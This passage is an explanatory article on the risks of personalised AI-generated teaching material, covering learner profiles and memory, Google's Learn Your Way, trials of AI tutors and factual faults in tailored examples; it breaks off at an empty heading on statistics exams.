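# Risks of personalised AI-generated educational content: accuracy, over-adaptation and learner autonomy

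## How a language model tailors an explanation to a learner

Personalised AI-generated educational content is teaching material that a language model writes, or rewrites, to fit information about one learner. It might be a textbook passage at a seventh-grader's reading level, a physics example about a favourite sport, or a comment on one wrong line of algebra. Human tutors also adjust their explanations, but only for a few students at a time. A language model can do it for every student within seconds, and often nobody reads the result before the learner does. The examples may contain false statements, and the model may accept a student's mistake or misjudge what the student knows. Lessons may also become so comfortable, or so fully decided in advance, that the student learns less and makes fewer choices. All of these risks depend on what the model is given when it answers.

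### What the model has to go on

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) describes a large language model as a program that predicts the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text that precedes it. The program adds that token to the text and predicts again. The preceding text is usually much longer than what the learner typed. It tends to open with instructions from the company that runs the product, and it ends with the learner's latest question. In between, it may include facts about the learner, pages from a textbook and the conversation so far. Companies don't normally retrain the model for each student, so apart from some randomness in the output, two students who ask the same question get different answers because the text around the question differs. How well the model "knows" a learner therefore depends on which statements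 about the learner that text includes and whether those statements are true.

The most direct way to tell a model about a learner is through a form or an instruction, such as "grade 7, likes basketball". *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025) describes software that adds a line telling the model to adapt its responses to a user profile, then pastes in the profile, a structured file with entries such as native language and interests. In a variant, a second model uses the profile to produce a personalised version of the original message.

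Stored memory is less visible to the learner. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, the product could save notes about a user, mostly when the user asked it to. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past conversations and writes its own description of the user, and a 2026 redesign builds on that process. Users can read a summary and correct it, but old notes become outdated. In OpenAI's example, someone who once asked for dinner in Singapore keeps getting Singapore restaurants after flying home. Similarly, an AI tutor might keep relying on a note from last autumn that a student struggles with fractions, even if the student has since learned them. *DeepTutor* (2026) instead keeps the traces of earlier tutoring in a tree that the system can search at several levels of detail.

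The model can also infer things that the learner never said. *IP-Dialog* (2025) tests models on such inferences across twelve types of hidden attribute, including age, gender, income level and personality traits. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting as many attributes as possible from a conversation, even those that are only implied, with a confidence score for each. A score between 0.1 and 0.29 means "very speculative but plausible". Such a guess may be harmless when listed with its score, but it is riskier if a later step keeps the guess and drops the score.

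One product can use all of these routes. ChatGPT's study mode guides students through problems with questions and hints, and OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* advises them to state their level in the first message. With memory switched on, past chats may supply goals and a preferred style of explanation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the tool also asks questions to assess skill level. If a student writes "college", has a saved memory from high school, and answers like a beginner, the model receives all three signals in the same text, and the student cannot easily tell which one shaped the explanation.

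### Profile and state

A learner profile is stored information about a learner, such as grade, interests, background and past conversations. A learner state is the learner's current condition, such as what she understands and whether she is confused or fed up. The extraction prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* is meant to produce a profile, since it is limited to stable, general traits and excludes one-time statements. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses the learner state instead, giving the assistant a prompt with the user's current memories, thoughts and feelings. This is possible because the researchers simulate the user and so know the true state. A tutor working with a real learner has to infer it from messages like "ok, I think I get it".

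A detailed learner profile can contain very little information about what the learner understands at a given moment. In *Learning Context Matters*, Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic learners from the statistics of a standard questionnaire on motivation and study habits. One of these learners finds it hard to persist with dull material, believes that effort will bring results, and often feels uneasy in exams. A calculus teacher could find this useful, but it doesn't show whether the learner followed the last step of an explanation.

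In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) classified 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Sixty-two had an explicit teaching policy, but only 20 explicitly modelled the learner's state, and 14 used their estimate of that state to choose a later action. These counts cover research papers, so they don't show how common these features are in commercial products.

### What changes in the lesson

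Reading level is the easiest thing to adjust, partly because there is a formula for it. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, meant to match US school grades, is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. Under Newton's third law, when one body pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard in the opposite direction. *Newton’s Third Law of Motion*, a section of a free OpenStax physics textbook, states the law formally in one sentence of 31 words and 50 syllables, which scores about 15.5, or university level. A constructed rewrite, "When you push on a thing, it pushes back on you. The two pushes are the same size. They point in opposite ways", scores about 1. Replacing its last sentence with "So they cancel out", which is false, barely changes the score, because the formula measures only the length of words and sentences, not accuracy.

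A language model can change its examples to suit a learner's interests while keeping the principle the same. It can also tailor its feedback to a particular error, but it first has to work out what kind of error it is. A student who writes that a rocket rises by pushing on the ground or the air behind it probably holds a misconception, a stable false belief about the subject. OpenStax lists this one as common. In fact, the rocket pushes gas backward and the gas pushes the rocket forward, which works even better in a vacuum. The model should challenge the misconception, for example by asking what the rocket would push against in space. A student who understands thrust but drops a minus sign has made a slip and needs only a nudge. One who has never met the idea of thrust has a gap and needs an explanation.

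A tutor can also vary how much help it gives. Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do a task she could not yet do alone. In one OpenStax problem, a professor pushes a loaded cart, and the student must decide which objects to treat as a single system before calculating the acceleration. A tutor might choose the system for her the first time and ask only which external forces act on it. For this help to remain scaffolding, the tutor has to stop choosing the system for her, perhaps as soon as the next problem.

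Software can also tailor the order and difficulty of tasks. Adak and colleagues describe a high-school system that paired a language-model tutor with a separate algorithm, which chose practice problems based on the student's interactions. They also describe tutor personas that differ in how directive they are, how much support they give and how much emotion they express.

### Choosing from a bank of checked items

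Adaptive teaching software is much older than language models. Adak and colleagues note that in early systems such as AutoTutor, people had to write all the teaching strategies, subject knowledge and feedback by hand. The software adapted mostly by choosing which prepared item came next.

Bayesian knowledge tracing is a classic way to choose what to explain. It keeps a running probability, p, that the student has mastered each skill. Let s be the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly, and g the chance that a student without it guesses right. After a correct answer, the probability of mastery becomes p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]. With p = 0.5, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a correct answer raises the probability to 0.82, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.11. The full method then raises the estimate slightly to allow for what the student learned from the attempt.

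An estimate of what a learner knows can be badly wrong. With older methods, the usual result is a problem that is too easy or too hard, but that somebody has written and checked. When a language model misjudges a learner, the error can shape the wording of an explanation that nobody has read. However, the older methods rely on prepared replies, which cannot address beliefs their writers did not foresee. They also need a clean series of right and wrong answers. Adak and colleagues point out that in conversation, evidence of what a student knows is buried in free-form language.

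### Learn Your Way, from chapter to audio lesson

Google's Learn Your Way, an experimental tool from September 2025, falls somewhere between these approaches. A language model rewrites a human-written textbook chapter using a profile that contains only the student's grade and an interest such as sports, music or food, both selected by the student (Elidan and Haramaty, *Learn Your Way*, 2025).

*Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) describes a system that adapts a textbook chapter to a student's grade level and interests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, first rewrites the chapter to the target grade on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. This rewrite is meant to keep the chapter's facts and coverage intact. The system then replaces only the passages that lend themselves to the student's interest, and highlights the new ones so the student can see which parts are tailored.

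The system uses this rewritten text to create all its other materials, including slides with optional narration, a mind map, and a main reading text with illustrations and embedded questions. In the audio lesson, one Gemini persona plays a teacher and another plays a student who has not seen the material, so that the student can voice common misconceptions for the teacher to correct. Each section has quizzes of five to ten multiple-choice questions, with feedback on the learner's strengths and weaknesses.

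One of the LearnLM Team's examples adapts an OpenStax explanation of Newton's third law into a basketball version and an art version. In the original, a swimmer pushes off the wall of a pool, and the wall pushes back equally hard, so she shoots away from it. The two forces don't cancel, because one acts on the wall and the other on the swimmer. A basketball version, constructed here for illustration, could have a player jumping for a rebound: her feet push down on the floor, and the floor pushes up on her just as hard. An art version could have a painter pressing a brush against a canvas, which pushes back and bends the bristles.

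Both rewrites work because they keep two bodies and two equal and opposite forces, with one force on each body. A rewrite could easily lose this structure and still read smoothly. For example, a basketball passage might pair the floor's upward push with the player's weight. Those forces both act on the player, so they are not a third-law pair, and during take-off they aren't even equal. The slides, audio lesson and mind map are all made from the rewritten text, so they could repeat the mistake. This error is hypothetical, and Google's expert raters gave the tool high marks for accuracy.

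Learn Your Way tailors material almost entirely to the student's profile. It can use quiz results to direct a student back to a section she found hard, but it does not yet adjust the material itself to her performance, which the LearnLM Team lists as future work.

Interest-based examples also raise the question of transfer, which is whether learners can apply what they learned to problems that differ from those they practised. A basketball fan who can explain the rebound has followed the example, but may not have learned Newton's law. One could check by asking her about a different case, such as the octopus in the OpenStax chapter that moves by squirting out water.

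### Telling a tailoring fault from an ordinary one

Studies of learning usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The effect is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the SD, which lets researchers compare tests with different scales. On the reading test that Google used to recruit students for its trial of Learn Your Way, the average was 6.4 out of 10 and the SD was 2.3. If one group beat another by half a point on such a test, the effect would be 0.5 / 2.3, or about 0.22 SD. But Google admitted only students who scored from 4 to 9, and excluding the highest and lowest scores reduces the SD, which makes the same difference a larger effect. If the admitted students' SD were 1.5, half a point would be an effect of about 0.33 SD.

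A measured difference shows the effect of tailoring only if the comparison isolates it. Delikoura and colleagues reviewed 70 empirical studies of language models in education and describe hallucinations (outputs that depart from the facts or misread the context) as a risk of the models themselves. A model can invent a date even when it knows nothing about the student. Google's trial doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because it compared the whole Learn Your Way package, including quizzes, with a plain PDF reader.

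Hatchett and colleagues tested whether information about a learner changes the teaching strategies a model chooses. They asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, to pick the five most important strategies from a list of 22. In one condition the model saw only the learning objective, and in the other it also saw a description of the learner. They ran the task 100 times in each condition and compared how often the model picked each strategy. They measured change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Because the objective stayed the same, any systematic shift must come from the learner information. However, the study tested only how the model plans, not the explanations a student would read.

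The same comparison works for explanations. An evaluator keeps the model, source chapter and question the same, removes what the text says about the learner, and generates the answer several times, because outputs vary. If the wording of the question also contains clues about the learner, this is harder, and the evaluator has to use a neutral version of the question. If the fault appears just as often without the learner information, untailored AI content has it too. If the fault becomes rarer, the tailoring is at least part of the cause.

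## Whether tailoring improves learning

To find out whether tailoring improves learning, researchers need to give some students tailored content and others untailored content that is just as good, then test both groups. Regenerating an explanation without the learner information only shows whether tailoring causes a fault. Most trials of AI tutors instead compare students who have an AI tutor with students who don't. The tutor may help because students practise more or get feedback sooner, which could also happen with a tutor that gave everyone the same replies.

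How much tailoring improves learning affects how much risk is worth taking. If it adds a lot, a school might reasonably accept an occasional false example or misjudged student. If the gains come from practice and feedback instead, the school could keep those and drop the tailoring.

### Explaining a learner's own mistake

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, came close to this comparison. They recruited 400 US adults online who could not yet write a constraint equation, which expresses a limit such as a fixed length of fencing. The screening problem described a farmer with 200 feet of fencing and a rectangular field that needs no fence on the side along a river. One correct answer is x + 2y = 200. The researchers excluded the 470 people who answered correctly.

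The others practised on three problems. In the first, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a yard with a 10-foot gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The second yard had internal fences, and the third used materials with different prices. After each answer, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers had assigned to them at random:

- **Correct answer:** whether they were right, and the correct equation.
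- **Generic explanation:** the same, plus a prewritten explanation and a labelled diagram.
- **Personalised explanation:** the generic explanation and, after a wrong answer, two or three sentences about that particular error, written on the spot by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- **Socratic tutoring:** a chat in which the same model held back the answer and asked questions that led towards it. If the participant still had no correct equation after six replies, the model gave it.

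A five-question test followed straight away. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one resembled the screening problem, and one combined several features.

| Feedback | Practised skills | Problem like the screening one | Combined problem | Minutes of practice | Agreement that feedback was helpful (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 4.2 |
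| Generic explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 5.0 |

Personalised explanations did not lead to detectably better test scores than generic ones. The personalised group scored lower on all three parts of the test, but those differences could easily be chance. The smallest p-value was .261, and researchers usually call a result significant only when the p-value is below .05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of feedback were equally good.

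On the practised skills, the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of personalised explanations from roughly 0.44 SD worse than generic ones to 0.12 SD better. A large benefit therefore looks unlikely in this setting, but a small one is still possible.

The ratings give some reason to doubt that how much people like a tutor shows how much they learn from it. Participants found the personalised explanations somewhat more helpful than the generic ones (p = .052) and felt somewhat better prepared for the test (p = .091), but neither difference was significant, and their scores tended to be lower. However, people who got any kind of explanation or tutoring rated their feedback as clearly more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer did, by 0.45 SD, yet they did not reliably learn more.

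Asher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design: they added the personalised text to the generic explanation instead of replacing it. People who had understood the generic explanation may not have needed the extra sentences, which also gave those who hadn't understood it more to read. Participants in this group solved about one of the three problems on their first attempt, so a typical participant saw only two personalised notes. Specific comments on dozens of mistakes over a term might do more, particularly if they replaced the general explanation.

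### What the Socratic tutor added

Socratic tutoring raised scores on the practised skills by 9 percentage points, or 0.24 SD, over the average of the two explanation groups. Asher and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction of no benefit before collecting any data, so they are less likely to have gone looking for a favourable result. But the p-value was .048, just under the usual .05 threshold, and the tutoring made no detectable difference on the other two parts of the test. Part of the 0.24 SD also comes from the personalised-explanation group's low scores, and the gap in average scores is 6 points when tutoring is compared with the generic explanation alone.

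In one sample tutoring conversation, a participant answered the dog daycare problem with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly wrote 2x + 2y. When the tutor brought the gate back, the participant removed a whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it, and the participant arrived at the right equation. Such conversations ended in a correct answer after 131 of the group's 206 errors.

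This is also tailoring, and arguably a better kind than a paragraph about the error, because the tutor keeps adjusting to the learner. But the Socratic group also got repeated attempts at each problem, smaller steps, an encouraging tone and nearly twice as much time, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Asher and colleagues note that people could write the sub-questions in advance for common errors, and that software can make students retry a problem without a language model. If a fixed series of questions worked as well, the benefit would come mostly from making people try again.

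The extra six minutes are a problem for the same reason, since the other groups might have caught up if they had spent that time on more practice problems. However, the Socratic group found its longer session less frustrating (by 0.39 SD) and more interesting (by 0.38 SD) than the explanation groups found theirs. Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their errors also scored higher and felt less frustrated. Correcting errors may have caused this, but people who find the subject easier would probably do better on all of these measures anyway.

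FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a similar result from an experiment on fractions. The 50-minute session combined AI help with mastery learning, in which students keep practising a skill until they can do it. Students who got this combination did better mainly on the easiest questions, which were most like the ones they had practised. In both experiments, the gain did not extend to the harder problems, which would have shown whether students could transfer what they had learned.

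### Learn Your Way against a PDF

The Learn Your Way trial is easier to misread because students with the tailored textbook did score higher. Google has published the trial in three papers: *An experimental evaluation of an AI-powered interactive learning platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2026), their 2025 preprint, and *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook*. All three describe 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area, the same chapter on the adolescent brain and the same entry test, so they count as one piece of evidence.

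The researchers randomly assigned 30 students to Learn Your Way and 30 to the chapter in a PDF reader. Everyone had 20 to 40 minutes to study. On a test immediately afterwards, the Learn Your Way group averaged 9.2 points out of 12 and the PDF group 8.2. On a shorter test three to seven days later, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0 out of 6. Given the spread of scores that Heldreth and colleagues report, both differences are about half a standard deviation, which is large for less than an hour of study.

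The evidence for these effects is weaker than their size suggests. The p-values were about .03, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which only count a difference in the direction they predicted. An ordinary two-sided test would give roughly .06 for each. With 30 students in a group, the true difference could be much smaller than half an SD, or possibly larger.

Even if the whole difference is real, tailoring may not be the cause. Every Learn Your Way student started in a version of the chapter split into short sections and took quizzes with feedback, while the PDF group had no quizzes. Trying to recall something makes it easier to remember later, so quizzes can raise scores even if every student gets the same ones. The quizzes were multiple-choice, as was part of the final test, so the Learn Your Way students also got some practice at the format. In interviews, students using Learn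 Your Way praised the quizzes, and some in the PDF group said they wanted something similar.

Learn Your Way students also studied for longer, almost 31 minutes on average compared with about 22 for PDF students. Heldreth and colleagues found no significant relationship between study time and score within either group, but with so few students they could easily have missed one.

In the published article, Heldreth and colleagues acknowledge that the trial lacked a control group with matching features, and they suggest adding quizzes not generated by AI to the control condition. That would improve the trial, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effects of the slides, audio lesson and shorter sections. A better trial would give both groups Learn Your Way with all its features, but rewrite the chapter for grade and interest in only one group. Heldreth and colleagues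 attribute much of the benefit to students choosing the format that suits them, but the trial doesn't test that either, because everyone with Learn Your Way had the choice.

### Examples matched to a learner's interests

*Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* gives one reason to expect a basketball example to help a basketball fan: people learn new ideas more easily when they can attach them to something they already know. A student who likes the example may also be motivated to read more carefully or keep going for longer.

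The second reason has better support so far. Heldreth and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and colleagues (2024) in which a language model replaced a vocabulary app's standard example sentences with sentences or short stories written for the individual learner. Learners were more motivated but did not learn more. Heldreth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Do and colleagues (2025) that turned textbook material into podcasts. Students enjoyed the podcasts more than the text, but their learning improved only in certain subjects.

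The Learn Your Way trial fits this pattern in one respect. Ninety percent of students who used Learn Your Way said they enjoyed it, compared with 57 percent of the PDF group. But after the test, the two groups rated their interest in the chapter's topic almost equally, averaging 3.3 and 3.2 on a four-point scale. If examples about music or video games had made brain development itself more appealing, the Learn Your Way average should have been clearly higher. This is weak evidence, because most students in both groups chose one of the top two ratings, which left little room for an increase.

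Students who like tailored material more could still learn more from it over a longer period. In a single session, researchers usually decide roughly how long everyone studies, so a more motivated student has few ways to benefit, whereas at home she might do an extra chapter. To test this, a study would have to follow students for weeks, let them decide how much to work, and compare tailored examples with equally lively examples that are the same for everyone. If the shared examples were duller, the tailored version might do better simply because its examples were better written.

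### Trials of whole tutors

Larger trials have given students an AI tutor for weeks or months. Their results vary widely, and none isolates the effect of tailoring.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 SD for students who took part for a full year. For comparison, Asher and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.32 SD for human tutoring across 36 studies.

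The AI tutor may have contributed little to the gains in the Khanmigo study. The gains resemble what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI, although they base that expectation on studies without random assignment. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but in the second year, when the researchers had detailed records, the typical student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, which give a tutor little information about a student's thinking to adapt to.

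Both groups had some tailoring, so this was not a comparison between tailored and untailored lessons. Khan Academy used each student's scores on a standard test to choose exercises at the right level, which does not require a language model. Some teachers in the comparison grades also used software that adapts to the student. The main difference between the groups was probably that the Khanmigo students spent roughly 30 extra minutes a week practising on Khan Academy.

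Results were better in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 SD, with the largest gains among stronger students. Google Cloud reports a larger gain for the same trial of 1,763 students, from the 50th to the 64th percentile (about 0.36 SD), but this figure applies to at least 12 hours of use. Students who reach 12 hours may attend more regularly or like maths more than others, so 0.26 SD is a safer guide to what a school could expect.

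By contrast, an AI tutor built into courses at a large US university undermined students' engagement and hurt their grades, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The trial, reported by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. It shows that giving students a tutor can do harm, but not that tailoring caused the harm. Students might, for instance, have relied on the tutor for work they would otherwise have done themselves.

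Cambridge University Press & Assessment reported in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one teaching by a person. According to a Xinhua report on the Chinese portal Eastmoney (2026), the researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at an English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human teacher, or a search engine with its AI features switched off. The students worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, and the researchers analysed answers from 149 of them. The AI tutor may have helped students keep up their effort, but the teachers were better at helping them master difficult problems and at reducing stress.

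Both the AI tutor and the teachers gave hints and withheld answers, and good teachers tailor constantly, so the study didn't compare adaptive teaching with a fixed lesson. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) mentions that the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, so one possible explanation for the teachers' better results is that they tailored better. If so, the study would be evidence for tailoring done well and against the AI version of it. An equally plausible explanation is that students try harder, or feel calmer, with a person next to them.

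Results from smaller trials also vary. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial at Harvard, where students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI physics tutor as from a well-designed class, and another in Ghana, where a maths tutor on WhatsApp produced gains of about 0.36 SD. Stanford's AI Hub for Education, in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 studies that can support causal claims about AI in education, up from 20 in its March review, and warned against treating the findings as broadly applicable to US schools. More trials of whole tutors will help schools choose products, but they won't show much about tailoring unless they include a group whose tutor works in the same way but knows less about the student.

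### Giving a tutor the student's history

A trial that began in UK schools in April 2026 compares two versions of an AI tutor that receive different amounts of information about the student. Eedi, which runs a maths platform for schools, writes multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a particular misconception, so a tutoring conversation can start from the misconception behind a student's wrong answer. According to the trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), one version receives the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception. The other also receives the student's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. A third group of students gets fixed lessons, and a fourth gets a human tutor.

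The difference between the two AI groups should show what a learner profile adds. It won't show whether responding to the student's mistake helps, because both versions do that. Students who get fixed lessons are only a rough comparison for that question, because they also don't have the conversation. An earlier and much smaller Eedi trial compared supervised AI tutoring with human tutoring, so it didn't test the value of using the student's history.

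Eedi's *Launched* reports that a human tutor reviews, edits or rejects every AI message before the student sees it. If the model relies on an outdated record, the human tutor can stop the message. The trial could therefore find a benefit from using student history that would shrink, or even reverse, if the same AI tutor worked without supervision.

The trial could also miss a small benefit. Eedi Labs calculated that the planned 375 students in each AI group would give it a 99 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD on a standard maths test, but only a 59 percent chance of detecting 0.1 SD. A gain of 0.1 SD would be larger than the average yearly gain from the whole Khanmigo programme. Eedi later reported a total of 1,525 students instead of the planned 1,200, which should improve those odds somewhat. It said it would share results in summer 2026.

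## Factual errors in tailored examples and scenarios

Even a small benefit from tailoring could be worth having if the tailored text were as accurate as the original, but a model that rewrites an edited passage produces sentences nobody has checked. If it replaces the OpenStax example of a swimmer pushing off a pool wall with one about a basketball player, it has to write new statements about what pushes on what, how hard, and what happens next. An editor can compare the new account of Newton's third law with the original chapter, but can't use the chapter to check the new example because it contains nothing about basketball.

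Tailoring also creates far more text to check. An editor could check 600 maths problems, but adapting each one to 20 interests produces 12,000 versions, and different reading levels multiply that number again. A publisher could still generate the versions once, check them and reuse them, but this isn't possible when the model writes a new version for every student who asks.

### Four kinds of fault

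The simplest error is a false statement. A model's explanation of waves for a music fan might include the claim that sound travels faster through air than through water, when the reverse is true.

A scenario can also contain only true statements and still not fit the principle. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (Ikram, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem asking for the product of −7 and −1.1, which a model rewrote for fans of the rock band Led Zeppelin. In one version, a fan buys seven stickers at $1.10 each. The answer is still 7.7, so a check that compared only the answers would pass it, but the student no longer practises multiplying two negative numbers.

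A model can produce unrealistic quantities when it keeps the original numbers but changes the context. Another problem in the same study gave the distance from the tip of a pizza slice to the crust as 7 inches. The basketball version used 7 inches as the radius of the court's centre circle. The geometry still works, but the circle is far too small for a real court.

Finally, a simplification can drop a condition that makes a statement true. "Everything falls at the same rate" is easier to read than "everything falls at the same rate if air resistance is small enough to ignore", but it is false for a feather falling through air. Rewriting for a lower grade encourages such cuts, because the Flesch-Kincaid formula assigns lower grades to shorter sentences and conditions make sentences longer. Models also leave out conditions without being asked to simplify. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025)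 includes DeepSeek R1's explanation of how to test a circuit. The method assumes that half of the circuit's gates lead through whichever point is tested, which isn't true of circuits in general.

### The jumping basketball player

Confusing the floor's push with the player's weight combines several of these faults. Suppose a model tells a basketball fan, "When you jump for a rebound, the floor pushes up on you with a force equal to your weight. This is Newton's third law."

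For example, a 70 kg player might accelerate upward at 5 m/s² while her feet are still on the floor. Her weight, the Earth's downward pull on her, is 70 × 9.8 = 686 newtons (N). By Newton's second law, the overall force on her is her mass times her acceleration, or 70 × 5 = 350 N upward. The floor has to balance her weight and supply another 350 N, so it pushes up with 686 + 350 = 1,036 N, about one and a half times her weight. If the floor's push only equalled her weight, she would never leave the floor.

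The true third-law pair is her push on the floor and the floor's push on her, each 1,036 N. Her weight, the Earth's 686 N pull on her, is paired with her equal pull on the Earth. *These are NOT Force Pairs*, from an online physics text, recommends swapping the subject and the object to find a force's partner. "The floor pushes the player" becomes "the player pushes the floor", which is not her weight.

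MIT BLOSSOMS's *Recognizing Forces Transcript*, from a teaching video, lists three rules for the forces in a third-law pair: they are equal and opposite, exist at the same time, and act on separate objects. The floor's push and the player's weight break all three rules. They differ by 350 N during the jump, the push disappears once she is in the air while her weight remains, and both act on her.

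So the constructed explanation misstates the size of the force and uses the wrong pair of forces to illustrate the law. It also leaves out the condition that she is standing still, when the floor's push does equal her weight. An editor who pictured her standing still might check the numbers and find nothing wrong.

Untailored material contains this mistake too. A study card from Varsity Tutors' *Newton's Third Law* gives weight and the supporting force from a surface as an example of the law. According to a teaching resource from NZIP, New Zealand's institute of physics, most incoming first-year students believe the related idea that third-law forces can cancel. A model could therefore have picked up the confusion from its training text. Tailoring can still make it worse, because the two forces are at least equal for the resting book on the study card, but not for a jumping player.

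### Checking personalised maths problems

Ikram and colleagues tested whether a model can catch such faults before a student sees them. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite 600 problems from ASSISTments, an online homework platform, to suit interests such as baseball and TikTok. Four "validator agents", each a model instructed to check one quality, then judged whether each rewrite was solvable and matched the original maths, had realistic details, was readable, and was "authentic", meaning suitable for and relatable to middle-school students. If a problem failed any check, a model revised it using the agents' comments, up to three times.

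Few of the rewritten maths problems failed on solvability, and almost none did after one revision. Failures of realism and authenticity were the most common, and most of the improvement came in the first round of revision. Realism failures were especially frequent in problems about baseball, the video game Mario Kart and the New York Knicks, and in units on measuring circles and on proportions, where quantities matter most.

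However, the agents that prompted the revisions also counted the remaining failures. A falling count therefore shows that more problems passed the agents' checks, which doesn't mean the problems were right. To test the agents' judgments, the researchers asked three people to judge 45 rewritten problems that had not been revised. The agents matched the majority verdict 80 percent of the time on readability, 67 percent on realism and only 51 percent on authenticity, about as often as a coin toss would. The three people also disagreed a great deal about authenticity.

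AI agents sometimes catch factual errors that human reviewers miss. In one problem, a baseball pitcher threw 7.1 innings in one game and 3.4 in another. The agents rejected it because innings are counted in thirds, one for each out, while the human reviewers accepted it. But the agents approved the basketball circle after its radius changed from 7 inches to 7 feet, even though a revision plan from another version of the same system gave the real radius as about 6 feet.

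In Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026), *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, eight seventh-grade teachers used a similar system, running on the older GPT-4o, to make 212 problems for their own students, and had the final say over the results. They accepted 166 problems without changes and gave 179 further instructions to fix the other 46. Ten of these instructions were explicitly about realism. One teacher objected to a problem in which people ate 7.5 boxes of macaroni and cheese, because nobody eats half a box. Another had to ask the model to restore the circles after it turned a problem about circles into a general one about proportions.

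The teachers pointed out no mathematical errors in the finished problems. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an audit because it depends on what eight people happened to notice while preparing lessons. Students noticed a few unrealistic details that both the agents and the teachers had missed. One wrote that a video game has no tax on items, and another that making eight sushi rolls a minute is "kinda absurd". Only six of 422 sets of student comments raised such points, although 18 described the maths as unclear.

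In *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) had models write new word problems, with solutions, for US grades 3 to 5. A problem passed if it was solvable, had an accurate and readable solution, was appropriate for the classroom and matched a given curriculum standard. Of the problems written by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 63.9 percent passed, compared with 92.8 percent for GPT-4o. The best result, 94.6 percent, came from the researchers' system, EDUMATH 30B, which combined an existing open model with a filter trained on teachers' judgements to discard weak problems. Without the filter, 87.3 percent of the same model's problems passed, so filtering cut the failure rate by more than half.

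These failures include confusing wording and mismatches with the curriculum, so they aren't all factual errors. A model also judged the problems. On a sample of 100, it agreed with two human reviewers about 75 percent of the time, but the reviewers agreed with each other only 76 percent of the time. The main comparison used problems written for a curriculum standard rather than a particular child's interests, so it shows how often generated problems fail even without that kind of tailoring.

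### Expert ratings of Learn Your Way

Whole chapters are harder to mark as right or wrong. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook*, education experts rated Learn Your Way on ten OpenStax sections, including the one on Newton's third law. Each section had three versions, each for a different combination of grade and interest, and three experts rated each component. The overall experience scored above 0.90 out of 1 on every criterion.

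On accuracy, raters gave 1 for content that was accurate and faithful to the source, 0.5 for content that might have "minor inaccuracies" or leave out some concepts, and 0 for major inaccuracies or claims that contradicted the source. An average of 0.90 is therefore possible even if one in five ratings is 0.5. The LearnLM Team reported average ratings, not error counts, so readers can't tell from them how many false statements a student would meet in a chapter.

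The accuracy criterion also covers both faithfulness to the source and the correctness of claims added through tailoring. Raters can check faithfulness by comparing a rewritten passage with the OpenStax original, but the original gives them no way to check new claims about basketball or cooking, and an education expert may know little about the student's hobby. Google was also evaluating its own product. Heldreth and colleagues disclose that the company funded the student trial of Learn Your Way, too, and helped design and analyse it.

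### Feedback on statistics exams

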